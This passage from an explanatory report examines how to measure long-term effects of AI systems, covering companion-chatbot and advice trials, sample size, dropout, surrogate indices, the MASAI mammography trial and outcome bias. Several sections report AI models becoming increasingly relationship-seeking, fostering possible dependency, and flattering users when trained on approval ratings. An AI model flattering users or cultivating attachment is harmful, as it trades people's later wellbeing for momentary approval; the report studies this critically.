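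That difference could mean that emotional conversations did harm, or that political ones did good. To find out, the researchers compared both groups with 1,506 people in a separate trial who had talked to the AI only once. The emotional group did about as well as these people, and the political group did better. This suggests that the emotional conversations were more a missed opportunity than a source of harm. But people were not randomly assigned between the two trials, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

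Over the month, 23% of participants became sadder about ending a conversation while liking the AI less, a change that early ratings would have missed. The researchers consider this a possible sign of dependency. They estimate that for every 23 people who used a relationship-seeking AI instead of a colder one, one more person showed the pattern. Nobody knows whether it would have lasted or eventually affected people's wellbeing.

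A smaller trial, *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025), assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on participants' social health. People who saw it as more humanlike reported that it affected their relationships more. The trial did not randomize how humanlike people found the chatbot, so their temperament could explain both that perception and the effects they reported.

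In the trial by Luettgau and colleagues, 75.6% of people who discussed a real problem with an AI followed its advice, compared with 59.5% in the hobby group. More than 60% followed the advice even when it was high-stakes. Those who discussed a real problem had no lasting gain in wellbeing over the hobby group. The difference in the combined score at follow-up was −0.02, with an interval from −0.07 to 0.04.

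Some participants talked to a version of the AI that had personal information about them. They followed its advice slightly more often than people whose AI lacked this information, and their wellbeing at follow-up was slightly higher, but no higher than in the hobby group. Because the hobby group also talked to an AI, the trial cannot show whether either kind of conversation was better than none.

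Luettgau and colleagues also checked whether the advice was safe. They trained a smaller model on professionals' ratings of good and harmful advice, and used it to screen every reply before participants saw it. Researchers then reviewed the flagged replies by hand and judged some of them potentially harmful, amounting to 0.09% of all the AI's messages. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one. These figures suggest that the model rarely gave a general population dangerous advice even before filtering, but participants used the filtered version. Like any check made at decision time, the screening could not catch advice that seemed reasonable but later turned out badly.

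### How many people a study needs

All these trials could have missed an effect as small as the job adviser's. To work out how many people a team would need, let $\sigma^2$ be the variance of the scores (the standard deviation squared) and $\delta$ the effect it wants to detect. With $n$ people in each group, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of $\sqrt{2\sigma^2/n}$. To be significant at the 5% level, the observed difference must exceed 1.96 standard errors. For an 80% chance of that happening, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger. Setting $\delta$ equal to 2.8 standard errors and solving for $n$ gives

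$$n = \frac{2(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} \approx \frac{15.7\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}.$$

In the example, life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, so the variance is 4. The last two columns show how many people the team must recruit if 95% remain at the end, as in the advice trial, or 37.1%, as in the Character.AI study.

| Effect to detect | Needed per group at the end | Recruits per group at 95% retention | Recruits per group at 37.1% retention |
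|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 points | 25,100 | 26,400 | 67,600 |
| 0.1 points | 6,270 | 6,600 | 16,900 |
| 0.2 points | 1,570 | 1,650 | 4,230 |
| 0.5 points | 250 | 260 | 680 |

Halving the effect quadruples the number of people needed, because the formula squares the effect. If only half of those offered the adviser use it, the average effect halves to 0.025 points, and detecting it takes about 100,000 people per group even if nobody drops out.

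Adjusting for people's scores at the start of a study reduces the number of participants needed. If scores at the start and end have a correlation of 0.6, the adjustment removes 36% of the variance, and the 25,100 falls to about 16,100. By contrast, a trial that simply compares two groups, with 183 people in total, has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if the effect is at least 0.41 standard deviations, about sixteen times the adviser's effect. Academic researchers would struggle to pay for a big enough study. A developer whose product a million people use each year could run one more easily, but would still have to persuade many of them to answer a survey three years later.

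### Why dropout is more than a loss of numbers

Recruiting 67,600 people per group would leave enough at the end only if those who stayed resembled those who left. Suppose the adviser's average loss of 0.05 points comes from 2.5% of clients losing two points each, while everyone else is unaffected. Suppose also that 37.1% of the unaffected people answer the final survey but only 20% of the harmed ones do, perhaps because they are too discouraged to bother. Among those who answer, the average loss is

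$$2 \times \frac{0.025 \times 0.20}{0.025 \times 0.20 + 0.975 \times 0.371} \approx 0.027 \text{ points}.$$

The study would miss nearly half of the harm. Recruiting ten times as many people would make its estimate of 0.027 more precise but would not correct it, so the team would become more confident in a wrong number.

Dropout was selective in the Character.AI study. Of the 1,182 people in the first survey, 439 answered the second, on average twelve months later. About 60% of the original group had left the website through which the researchers recruited them. The odds of returning were about 27% lower for people whose baseline wellbeing was one standard deviation higher, and about 37% lower for people whose chatbot use was one standard deviation more intensive. Average life satisfaction fell from 4.99 in the first survey to 4.41 in the second, but part of that fall may only reflect who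 returned.

Zhang and colleagues tried to correct for dropout with a method developed by the economist James Heckman. It uses each person's answers to the first survey to estimate their chance of returning, then adds a term based on that chance to the model of later wellbeing. The method works best when some variable affects whether people return but not their wellbeing. The number of surveys people had completed on the recruitment site may come close, as it strongly predicted who returned. But no such model can recover what happened to someone who left for reasons the first survey didn't record, such as a breakdown in month eight, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge.

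Without assumptions about the people who left, the team can learn very little from the data. If 62.9% of a group is missing and the scale runs from 0 to 10, the group's true average could lie anywhere in a range 6.3 points wide. Money would usually be better spent on keeping participants than on recruiting more. The team could collect several ways to reach each participant, pay participants more for completing the last survey, and make an intensive effort to contact a random sample of those who don't reply. Official records could fill some of the remaining gaps.

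### What a year of observation adds

The Character.AI study followed people for much longer than any of the chatbot trials and observed how they chose to use chatbots. Those who used chatbots intensively at the start tended to still do so a year later. They also tended to use them more for companionship and to share more about themselves. At the second survey, heavier use was associated with lower wellbeing and less time with other people in person.

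Zhang and colleagues interpret this as consistent with chatbots displacing human company and so lowering wellbeing. The main difficulty is that the evidence for both steps comes from the second survey, when people reported their chatbot use, time with others and wellbeing all at once. Chatbot use at the start had no significant direct association with wellbeing a year later, after the researchers accounted for baseline wellbeing and later use. The link they found was indirect, through chatbot use at the second survey.

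Someone who loses a friend in month ten may become unhappy and start talking to a chatbot every night, which would produce the same pattern. The researchers asked about time with other people only in the second survey, so they could not check whether it had fallen. The indirect associations were also small, at 0.02 to 0.03 standard deviations of wellbeing for each standard deviation of earlier use.

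A randomised trial could separate these explanations, but asking people to use a companion chatbot heavily for a year would be expensive and, if heavy use is harmful, hard to justify. It might be easier to offer a random half of existing heavy users help to cut down. If their wellbeing improved relative to the others', that would be good evidence that heavy use had been lowering it.

### A trial that waited for the later outcome

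Medical researchers have more experience of following an AI system's effects beyond the first encouraging result. The MASAI trial assigned more than 105,000 women in Sweden's breast-screening programme to one of two groups. In the first group, AI highlighted suspicious areas on the mammograms and sorted them by risk, so that one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. In the second, two radiologists read every mammogram without AI.

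*Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women that found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 with AI and 5.1 without, a difference just short of significance. The radiologists' reading work fell by 44%. In the full group, the figures were 6.4 per 1,000 with AI and 5.0 without, a clear increase.

Finding more cancers at screening does not necessarily help women, because some of those cancers would never have made them ill. A better test is the number of *interval cancers*, which screening misses and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. If AI catches dangerous cancers early, there should be fewer interval cancers.

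The last women joined the trial in December 2022, and the interval cancer results appeared in January 2026. In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, a ratio of 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The researchers had decided beforehand to count AI as no worse than standard reading if they could rule out a rate more than 20% higher, and the upper bound of 1.18 is just inside that limit. The result does not show that AI reduced interval cancers, because the confidence interval also includes an increase.

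Some coverage was less careful. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) presented the difference as a 12% reduction, though it rests on 82 cases in one group and 93 in the other. Hall (2026), in *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*, quotes the researchers' statement that the study "was not powered to show superiority". Reliably detecting a difference of this size would take more than half a million women per group, according to the sample-size formula adapted to rates.

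MASAI had advantages that a study of career advice would lack. Doctors diagnose cancer by agreed criteria, so response shift doesn't arise, and the final analysis excluded only 19 women. Even so, its three analyses left out the outcomes that matter most to patients. *Augmentation or erosion* points out that none measured deaths from breast cancer or the number of women treated for cancers that would never have harmed them.

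### When the model changes before the results arrive

The MASAI trial tested version 1.7 of a commercial AI program called Transpara. Version 2.1 became available for clinical use in December 2024, about when the last participants reached the two-year mark and thirteen months before the interval-cancer results came out. Hospitals reading those results could already buy a newer version that the trial had not tested.

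Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, tested how much the update mattered by running both versions on 117,709 old screening examinations from Norway, where they already knew which women had later developed cancer. The new version gave its highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers with the highest score barely changed (45.0% with the old version and 44.5% with the new one), but 23 of the 200 moved up to that score and 24 moved down from it.

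Comparisons like this let researchers apply part of an old result to a new model. The new version seems unlikely to be much worse than the old one at flagging interval cancers, although Larsen and colleagues could not observe how radiologists would have responded to the new scores.

A team could not do the same for the job adviser, because a client's second message depends on the first reply, while a mammogram stays the same whichever program reads it. With a new model, the client would have had a different conversation and might have made a different decision, so the team can learn little about the new model's effects from how her life went after she talked to the old one.

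The team could instead keep the old model running for the people in the study. The result would be clear, but it would apply to a product that nobody else still uses. Or the team could let participants receive each update as other users do. That would measure the effect of having the adviser for three years, across all its versions, but a harmful version could cancel out a helpful one, and the team would not know which version had caused which effect. Zhang and colleagues had a harder form of this problem because they had no access to Character.AI's internal changes, so they could not tell whether their participants used the same models in the second year as in the first.

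A more promising approach is to study a behaviour that successive models share. Kirk and colleagues adjusted the internal activity of one model, Llama-3.1-70B, to make it more or less relationship-seeking, rather than comparing commercial products. Their scale ran from −1 to +1, with 0 as the model's normal behaviour. They then tested 100 other models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that relationship-seeking had been increasing. The typical 2025 model behaved like theirs at about 0.28, and people became most attached at around 0.5.

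These results can inform decisions about models that did not exist when the trial began, since a developer can measure in an afternoon how relationship-seeking a new model is. But the results apply only if being relationship-seeking has the same effect in the new model as it had in Llama. That becomes less certain as models change in other ways, such as by remembering years of conversations, and only another trial can check it.

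## Estimating long-term effects from early signs

A team that can't wait three years for a trial of the job adviser can estimate the later effect from early measurements, called surrogates. Cancer trials often use the size of a tumour, which doctors can measure long before they know how long a patient will live. For the adviser, the team might measure clients' mood and social contact after two months and use these to estimate how satisfied the clients will be in three years.

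One early measurement rarely captures everything that matters later. In *The Surrogate Index*, Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025) explain how to combine several into a single prediction of the later outcome, called a *surrogate index*. The weight on each measurement comes from data rather than from someone's opinion of its importance.

### How the method works

The team needs two sets of data. The older set comes from people whom researchers followed long enough to record both the early measurements and the later outcome. These people need not have used the adviser. The newer set comes from a short trial that gives the adviser to a random half of participants. It contains the early measurements but not the later outcome, which hasn't happened yet.

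Let $S$ be a person's early measurements, $X$ what the team knew about her beforehand (such as her age and baseline satisfaction), and $Y$ her life satisfaction after three years. From the older data, the team learns the average later satisfaction of people with given early measurements and background:

$$\mu(s,x) = E[Y \mid S=s,\ X=x].$$

This function is the surrogate index. The team then uses it to predict later satisfaction for everyone in the new trial. Let $A$ be 1 for people who got the adviser and 0 for the others. In a simple randomised trial, the estimated long-term effect is the difference between the two groups' average predictions:

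$$\hat\tau = E[\mu(S,X) \mid A=1] - E[\mu(S,X) \mid A=0].$$

If the index is a weighted sum, the team multiplies the adviser's effect on each early measurement by that measurement's weight and adds up the results.

Suppose an older survey shows that, among people with equal social contact, each extra point of mood at two months goes with 0.5 points more life satisfaction three years later. Among people in an equally good mood, each extra weekly hour spent with others in person goes with 0.1 points more. In the new trial, the adviser raises mood by 0.20 points but cuts in-person contact by 1.5 hours a week, perhaps because clients now take their problems to the adviser instead of to friends. The estimated effect on life satisfaction is

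$$0.5 \times 0.20 - 0.1 \times 1.5 = 0.10 - 0.15 = -0.05 \text{ points}.$$

A three-year trial would have needed 25,100 people per group to detect this same small loss. A trial using the index needs fewer because the index excludes variation in later satisfaction that the early measurements do not predict. If the index explains 30% of the variation in later satisfaction, the variance falls from 4 to 1.2, and the sample-size formula in the previous section gives about 7,500 people per group. Fewer of them would drop out in two months than in three years.

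But the answer depends heavily on the weights. If an hour of contact were worth less than 0.067 points instead of 0.1, the same trial would suggest that the adviser helps, so a team that reports −0.05 is relying on the older survey as much as on its own trial.

### Three assumptions

Athey and colleagues prove that the calculation gives the true average effect if three assumptions hold. In the formulas below, $\perp$ means "is statistically independent of", and the vertical bar means "among people with the same".

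*Unconfoundedness* means that, among people with the same recorded background, who got the adviser had nothing to do with how their lives would otherwise have gone:

$$A \perp \big(Y(0),\,Y(1),\,S(0),\,S(1)\big) \mid X.$$

Here $Y(1)$ and $Y(0)$ are a person's later satisfaction with and without the adviser, and $S(1)$ and $S(0)$ are her early measurements in each case. Random assignment guarantees this.

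*Surrogacy* means that, once the team knows someone's early measurements and background, learning whether she had the adviser would not improve its prediction of her later satisfaction:

$$A \perp Y \mid S, X.$$

This holds only if the adviser affects later satisfaction entirely through what the early measurements capture. Suppose it persuades some clients to cash in their pensions. At two months they may be as cheerful and sociable as other clients, and the loss shows only when the money runs out. If this lowers average satisfaction by a further 0.03 points, the true effect is −0.08, but the index still gives −0.05. *When Do Surrogate Metrics Work?* (2026) describes effects that bypass the surrogate as common in practice.

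*Comparability* means that people with the same early measurements and background have the same later prospects in the older data as in the trial. If $P$ records which data set a person belongs to, then

$$P \perp Y \mid S, X.$$

The older data must also include people like those in the trial. A survey from 2015 could fail both requirements. Someone who was cheerful in 2015 may have had a promotion or a new friend, while someone in the trial may be cheerful because a chatbot keeps agreeing with her. Even if their mood scores are equal, there is little reason to expect their next three years to be similar. Athey and colleagues point out that earlier work on surrogates assumed comparability without stating it.

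The team cannot use the method's data to test whether surrogacy and comparability hold, because it doesn't know both the treatment and the later outcome for anyone in the data. Someone who understands how advice affects lives has to judge whether the early measurements miss an important way that the advice affects the later outcome. Adding measurements can make surrogacy more plausible. Athey and colleagues give the example of an education programme that affects wages through mathematical, language and social skills, so a test of only one would miss the others.

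If the assumptions fail, the calculation still gives a valid estimate of the treatment's effect on the index, which is a weighted summary of early results. That may be worth knowing, but it isn't a valid estimate of the effect on life satisfaction in three years.

### The California job programme

Athey and colleagues tested their method on a case where the later outcome was already known. In the 1980s, California set up Greater Avenues to Independence (GAIN), a programme to help people on welfare find work. Researchers ran a randomised trial and recorded employment each quarter for the next nine years. In Riverside, where staff urged people to take any job they could find, 4,405 people were in the programme and 1,040 in the comparison group. The programme raised the average employment rate there by 6.4 percentage points over the nine years.

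Athey and colleagues then pretended not to know the later results from Riverside. Their older data came from 13,725 people at three other GAIN sites, without the record of who had been in the programme. Their surrogates were employment, earnings and welfare receipt in the first few quarters. The table compares the index with a simpler method, which assumes the average effect so far will last for the full nine years.

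| Quarters of early data | Average effect so far (percentage points) | Surrogate index (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.9 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 8.7 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 10.4 | 4.2 |
| 6 | 11.7 | 6.1 |
| 12 | 10.8 | 6.5 |
| 24 | 8.5 | 6.4 |

With six quarters of data, the index came close to the true effect of 6.4 points, seven and a half years before the trial's last data came in. The simpler method gave nearly double the true effect, because Riverside's early advantage faded. Athey and colleagues report that the index's standard error was also 35% lower than that of the estimate from the actual long-term data. But with only one quarter of data, the index was badly wrong, because employment in the first three months poorly predicts employment over the next nine years and much of the programme's effect had yet to appear.

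Athey and colleagues had the full records, so they could also check the assumptions. With surrogates from one quarter, people in the programme later had employment rates 5.2 percentage points higher than people outside it with the same early records, so the surrogacy assumption clearly failed. With surrogates from six quarters, the gap was 0.4 points and could easily have been due to chance. *Orthogonal Learner for Estimating Heterogeneous Long-Term Treatment Effects* (2026) reanalysed the GAIN data to estimate how the effect differed from person to person, and the errors in its estimates also shrank as it used more quarters.

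The comparability assumption failed even with six quarters of early records. Employment in Riverside was 1.1 points lower than among people elsewhere with the same early records and background, a gap too large to attribute to chance. The index probably stayed accurate because a gap that is the same for everyone shifts both groups' predictions equally, so it cancels out when the groups are compared. The gap would not have cancelled out if it had been larger for people with early jobs.

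The estimate depended heavily on the assumptions of surrogacy and comparability. Dropping either one would have left the team unable to say whether the programme had helped. The same six quarters of data would be consistent with any effect from −18.6 to +12.4 points without surrogacy, and from −7.6 to +19.4 points without comparability.

GAIN was also a favourable test, because the older data came from other sites of the same programme and the first six quarters were part of the nine-year average that the index had to predict. Athey and colleagues hope that researchers will build up a library of indices that have matched known long-term results, so that a future job programme could use one. Before an index for AI advice could be added, long trials of AI advice would have to show that it matched long-term results.

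### When a good early sign points the wrong way

If the team had measured only mood, it would have multiplied 0.20 by 0.5 and concluded that the adviser raises later satisfaction by 0.10 points. Statisticians call this kind of error the *surrogate paradox*. The adviser improves mood, and people in a better mood tend to be more satisfied later, yet the adviser makes people less satisfied in the end. The estimate could be even higher than 0.10 if the team also left contact with friends out of its analysis of the older survey. Cheerful people often see more of their friends, so the analysis would attribute some of the benefit of friendship to mood and give mood a weight above 0.5.

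The paradox can also arise when nothing bypasses the surrogate. Perhaps an easy-going temperament makes people both cheerful now and satisfied later. Mood would then predict satisfaction in the older survey even if cheering people up had no effect on their later satisfaction. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) shows how hidden causes like this can lead a company to make a change that increases engagement in the short term but drives more users away later.

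The paradox can arise from averaging alone. Suppose half of the adviser's clients gain 0.6 points of mood, but their later satisfaction doesn't depend on mood. The other half lose 0.2 points of mood, and their later satisfaction falls by one point for each point of mood lost. Average mood then rises by 0.2 points, while average satisfaction falls by 0.1.

The best-known real case is the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, so doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed those beats. The trial enrolled patients whose extra heartbeats had already been suppressed by a drug, then randomly assigned them to that drug or a placebo. After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died, compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (*New England Journal of Medicine*,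 1991).

The extra beats were partly a sign of a damaged heart, and suppressing them did not repair the damage. The drugs could also trigger fatal heart rhythms, a danger that counting extra beats did not reveal. The drugs more than doubled the death rate, but a larger study of heartbeats would only have made doctors more confident in them.

A client's rating of her conversation is also a surrogate. Training on ratings treats her approval as an index with a single measurement, usually without older data showing how well approval predicts how her life goes later. In the three-week sycophancy trial, an index that also included people's satisfaction with their social lives would at least have shown the loss that ratings missed.

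### Nine trials in poorer countries

One success in California is weak evidence of how often the method works. Bernard, Lee and Wang (2023), in *Estimating long-term treatment effects without long-term outcome data*, repeated this kind of test on nine randomised trials in Africa, Asia and Latin America. The programmes included cash grants, deworming and psychotherapy, and the trials followed people for 5 to 20 years. For each trial, the researchers built an index from the comparison group, hid the later results, and checked how close the index's estimate came to the real effect.

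The mean true effect was 0.105 standard deviations, and the index underestimated it by about 0.05 on average. The shortfall was similar whether the researchers used ordinary regression or machine learning. It was greater for larger effects. Across the trials, a true effect of 0.3 standard deviations would typically come out as only 0.09. If the job adviser's index underestimated effects in the same proportion, a loss of 0.05 points would look like 0.015, and a developer might reasonably ignore it.

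Bernard and colleagues suggest that the surrogates missed some of the ways the programmes helped. Deworming, for example, may raise a child's later income through both schooling and social skills. If the surveys record only schooling, the index misses the effect through social skills.

They also argue that the predictions varied much less than the real outcomes, which pulled the treated group's predictions towards the average. That explanation is less convincing, because predictions from a regression always vary less than the outcomes, even when they are right on average for people with the same early measurements. The narrower spread alone doesn't show that the estimated effect is biased.

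Using all the available surrogates instead of the single best one reduced the index's bias only slightly, from an average error of −0.059 standard deviations to −0.049. The bias was also no smaller when the index predicted individual outcomes more accurately. A measurement can predict later outcomes very well even if the programme doesn't change it. For instance, childhood height might predict adult income, but a cash grant to a 30-year-old will not affect her height.

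The index was biased, but its standard errors were about half the size of those from the real long-term results. Bernard and colleagues therefore recommend treating it as a reasonable lower bound on the true effect. That makes sense if the paths it misses work in the same direction as the paths it measures, as schooling and social skills probably do. But the job adviser improves mood while reducing contact with friends, so an index that omitted contact would be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

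The nine trials may also make the method seem more accurate than it is. Researchers are more likely to pay for a long follow-up when the early effects look strong and likely to last, and lasting effects are easier to predict.

### What online platforms have found

Technology companies have much more practice than economists at estimating long-term effects from early signs, because they run thousands of experiments a year and most last a few weeks at most. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and 4 universities agreed on at a one-day workshop. Most thought that effects seldom change direction between the short and the long run. In 2012, for example, Microsoft researchers said they could not find any experiment in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction.

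The workshop also cites *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2023), a study of 1,098 changes to Netflix's recommendation software. An index based on the first 14 days led to the same statistical conclusion as the real results after 63 days in about 95% of cases.

That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because about 79% of the 63-day results were not statistically significant, so always answering "no clear effect" would have been right about 79% of the time. The index identified only 65% of the changes that were significantly beneficial at 63 days. Of the changes it classed as beneficial, 79% were significantly beneficial at 63 days. The first 14 days also counted towards the 63-day average, which guaranteed some agreement.

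But the index never recommended a change that turned out to be significantly harmful. The Netflix researchers argue that missing a third of the good changes is acceptable because shorter tests let the company try many more ideas. An AI developer could accept the same tradeoff for features that might improve people's lives. It is a poor tradeoff for detecting harm, because testing more ideas doesn't help the people hurt by a harmful one that the tests missed.

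The exceptions that Sigerson and colleagues list are especially relevant to AI advice. Facebook began sending some users only the notifications most relevant to them. These users spent less time on the site at first, but after a year they were spending more than the comparison group. In another experiment, Facebook removed some quality checks, including a penalty for clickbait, from its ranking software for a random group of users. After one month those users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than everyone else.

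YouTube ran a similar test in the other direction, lowering the ranking of videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it recovered and was higher than the comparison group's by three months. When Bing deliberately gave people worse search results, they worked harder to refine their searches but gradually came back less often.

In each case, lower quality increased activity at first and reduced it later. The experts listed changes to content quality among the areas where reversals are more common. Flattery from an AI adviser looks like a change of this type, so the fact that reversals are rare overall is only weak reassurance that flattery won't cause one.

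That general rarity is also hard to verify. Companies usually stop a test early if the results are very good or very bad, and keep long comparison groups mainly for their most important changes. Sigerson and colleagues acknowledge that systematic public evidence is scarce. They conclude that nothing can replace a well-run long-term experiment, even for a company that only wants to know whether its index works.

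Most importantly, these experiments mostly measured usage, retention and revenue, not wellbeing. *Targeting for long-term outcomes* (2020) found that an index built after the first month gave estimates indistinguishable from those based on customers' actual revenue over 18 months. A company can use such an index to decide whom to offer a discount, but not to learn whether customers were glad they stayed. More use can mean less benefit, as in the platform model by Kleinberg and colleagues, so the job adviser's developer could make clients worse off by relying on an index, even if it perfectly predicted how often they will consult the adviser in 2029.

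The workshop's lessons about method still apply. The experts often preferred a simple index to an elaborate one, because colleagues stop trusting a number when nobody can explain why it changed. They also discussed an example of Goodhart's law. If users who are active on day seven tend to stay, a team may be tempted to send everyone a notification that day, which would raise activity without giving anyone more reason to stay. Similarly, if an AI is trained to raise its clients' mood at two months, that mood could stop predicting their later satisfaction.

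### Hidden causes and systems that stay in use

Several researchers have tried to make the method work under weaker assumptions. *The Proximal Surrogate Index* (Hung and Chen, 2026) deals with hidden causes such as motivation. Motivated people may find jobs sooner after a training programme and also earn more ten years later. If the programme gets some unmotivated people into work early, an ordinary index will overestimate their later earnings, because in the older data most people with early jobs were motivated.

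Nobody can measure motivation directly, so Hung and Chen use two kinds of indirect evidence. The first is a measure such as a test score from before the programme, which reflects ability or drive but is not affected by the training. The second is a measure such as a later survey of how confident people feel about looking for work, which must not itself affect earnings once job history is accounted for. With both, they can estimate how much early employment itself contributes to later earnings. In data from Job Corps, an American training programme, the method closely matched the experimental results in cases where the ordinary index was biased.

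For the job adviser, a personality questionnaire completed before the trial might be evidence of temperament. But the team would have to defend new assumptions about what the questionnaire does and doesn't reflect. The method still requires that the adviser has no long-term effects except through what the early measurements capture, so it would not detect the lost pensions.

The older data can also mislead if early success led to further help. Suppose people who were in a good mood at two months were more likely to sign up for a training course, and the course made them more satisfied later. The index would count the course's effect as an effect of mood. *Estimating the Long-Term Effects of Novel Treatments* (2021) shows that an index built from such data exaggerates the effect of a new treatment, and proposes removing the effect of the later help before building the index.

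A problem specific to products like the adviser is that people keep using them. GAIN was a programme that people went through, after which researchers could watch its effects play out. A client may consult an AI adviser every week for three years. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments*, point out that the standard index estimates

$$E[Y(\text{adviser for two months, then none}) - Y(\text{no adviser})],$$

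while the developer of a permanent product needs

$$E[Y(\text{adviser for three years}) - Y(\text{no adviser})].$$

If the adviser gradually weakens a client's habit of talking to friends, most of the damage may come after the second month, too late for the early measurements to include it.

Huang and colleagues propose predicting long-term effects one period at a time. They estimate how the treatment and this month's measurements affect next month's, then repeat the step until they reach the target date. They tested the method on two experiments, each with more than a million users, at WeChat, a Chinese messaging and social network. It cut bias by about 60% on average compared with simpler ways of projecting the early results forward. The method works only if the process linking one month to the next stays the same. A client who has come to rely on the adviser may respond to it differently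 in her thirtieth month than in her second, and two months of data would not show that.

### Predicting averages and predicting lives

Probably no one can reliably predict an individual's life satisfaction three years ahead. The best-known demonstration of this difficulty is the Fragile Families Challenge. Researchers gave 160 teams thousands of facts about more than 4,000 American families, collected from a child's birth to age nine. The teams had to predict six outcomes at age 15, including the child's school grades and whether the family had been evicted. Matthew Salganik and colleagues reported in 2020 that the best models explained only about 20% of the variation in grades and material hardship, and about 5% in the other outcomes. These models did little better than a simple one with four variables.

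A surrogate index can estimate an average effect well even if it predicts individual outcomes poorly. Suppose the index for the job adviser explains 20% of the variation in later satisfaction, which has a standard deviation of 2 points. Its prediction for one client will typically be wrong by about 1.8 points, too much to be useful in advising her whether to resign. But if those errors are unrelated to who got the adviser, most of them cancel out over a large group. Across 25,000 people, the average prediction would typically be off by about 0.011 points.

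The condition about the errors matters most. If the adviser causes harm that the early measurements miss, predictions for the people it advises will be too high on average, and a larger sample won't correct this. A model could have won the Fragile Families Challenge and still be a bad surrogate index. Consistent with this, Bernard and colleagues found that accuracy in predicting individual outcomes had little to do with bias in the estimated effect.

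Because of this difference, a human reviewer could use an index to decide whether a new version of the adviser is likely to be worse for clients in general, but not whether a particular reply is right for the person who asked.

### Refugee placement by early employment

Some AI systems already use an early sign to make decisions about individual families. In 2018 Kirk Bansak and colleagues described in *Science* an algorithm for deciding where to settle refugees. It learns from past arrivals which kinds of people found work in which places, then assigns new arrivals to raise expected employment within each place's capacity. For the United States, the early sign was whether refugees had a job 90 days after arrival. In tests on historical data from the United States and Switzerland, Bansak and colleagues estimated that the algorithm would have raised employment by roughly 40 to 70% over the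 actual placements. The American resettlement agency HIAS has used similar software, called Annie, since 2018.

The predictions for any one family are uncertain, but an agency that places thousands of people could still do better on average by following them. Whether those people go on to live better lives depends on how well having a job at 90 days predicts their later wellbeing. A job brings income, independence and often friends, so it is a sensible early sign. American agencies also already recorded it, which makes it practical to use but isn't evidence that it predicts wellbeing.

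Riverside gives some reason for caution. Its staff pushed people into any available job, and the average effect on employment by the sixth quarter was almost twice the average over nine years. Software that chooses towns by how quickly people find work there may similarly favour places with plenty of casual work over places with language classes. A mother who starts in a packing plant in her second month counts as a success at 90 days, even if five years later she still works there and can't use her nursing qualification because she never had time to learn English.

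An agency could reduce this risk by building an index that includes language learning, housing stability and children's school attendance, with weights estimated from the records of refugees who arrived years earlier. The Swiss part of the study by Bansak and colleagues used employment in the third year, which requires less guesswork about long-term effects than employment at 90 days. But the index's weights would come from families whom officers had placed by other methods, and a town that suited the few families sent there might not suit the larger number the software would send. If many new arrivals compete for the same jobs, early employment may no longer predict how their lives turn out as it did for earlier refugees.

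## Judging decisions after their results are known

An index of early signs can suggest that a new version of the job adviser is worse for clients in general, but it cannot show whether the adviser was right to encourage a particular client to resign. Reviewing her case three years later, when the outcome is known, seems like a way to find out.

### How a retrospective review works

The review team starts work on the day of the advice by saving the conversation, the model version and whatever the adviser knew about the client. It also asks the client what matters most to her in the decision and what she would do without the advice, because her memory of both will change. It sets the review date in advance so that nobody can pick a moment when the results look good.

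Three years after the AI gives someone career advice, the team interviews her and collects outcomes such as her employment, income and life satisfaction. It then gives the case to a panel of career counsellors who have no connection with the developer, and they score the decision. The team should choose cases at random, because a panel that saw only complaints would miss reckless advice that happened to work. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, remark that people seldom set up inquiries into decisions that turned out well.

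Suppose the adviser encouraged a client to join a start-up, which folded fourteen months later. The panel has to keep three questions apart:

- **Did things go well?** They did not. She was out of work for five months.
- **Did the advice cause that?** Perhaps not. Her old employer closed its office the same spring, so she might have lost her job anyway.
- **Was the advice right, given what was known?** The start-up had two years' funding, and the client had savings and wanted to take a risk while she was young. Many counsellors would have given the same advice.

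Surveys and official records can show how things went. Finding out whether the adviser caused the outcome requires a comparison with similar people who didn't use it. Whether the advice was right depends on what the adviser knew or could have asked that day, not on the start-up's later collapse.

People who build data sets for AI often fail to separate whether a decision was sound from how it turned out. Helzner (2026), in *Evaluating AI Decisions Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of software that decides which insurance claims need a specialist. A claim may look routine and then become expensive for reasons nobody could have anticipated. If the insurer labels the original decision "incorrect" because of the cost, the label partly reflects bad luck.

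### Outcome bias

Even people who accept all this find it hard to ignore a result. Baron and Hershey gave 20 students descriptions of medical decisions. In one, a 55-year-old man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from the operation. His physician decided to go ahead. The students rated the quality of thinking behind the decision from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

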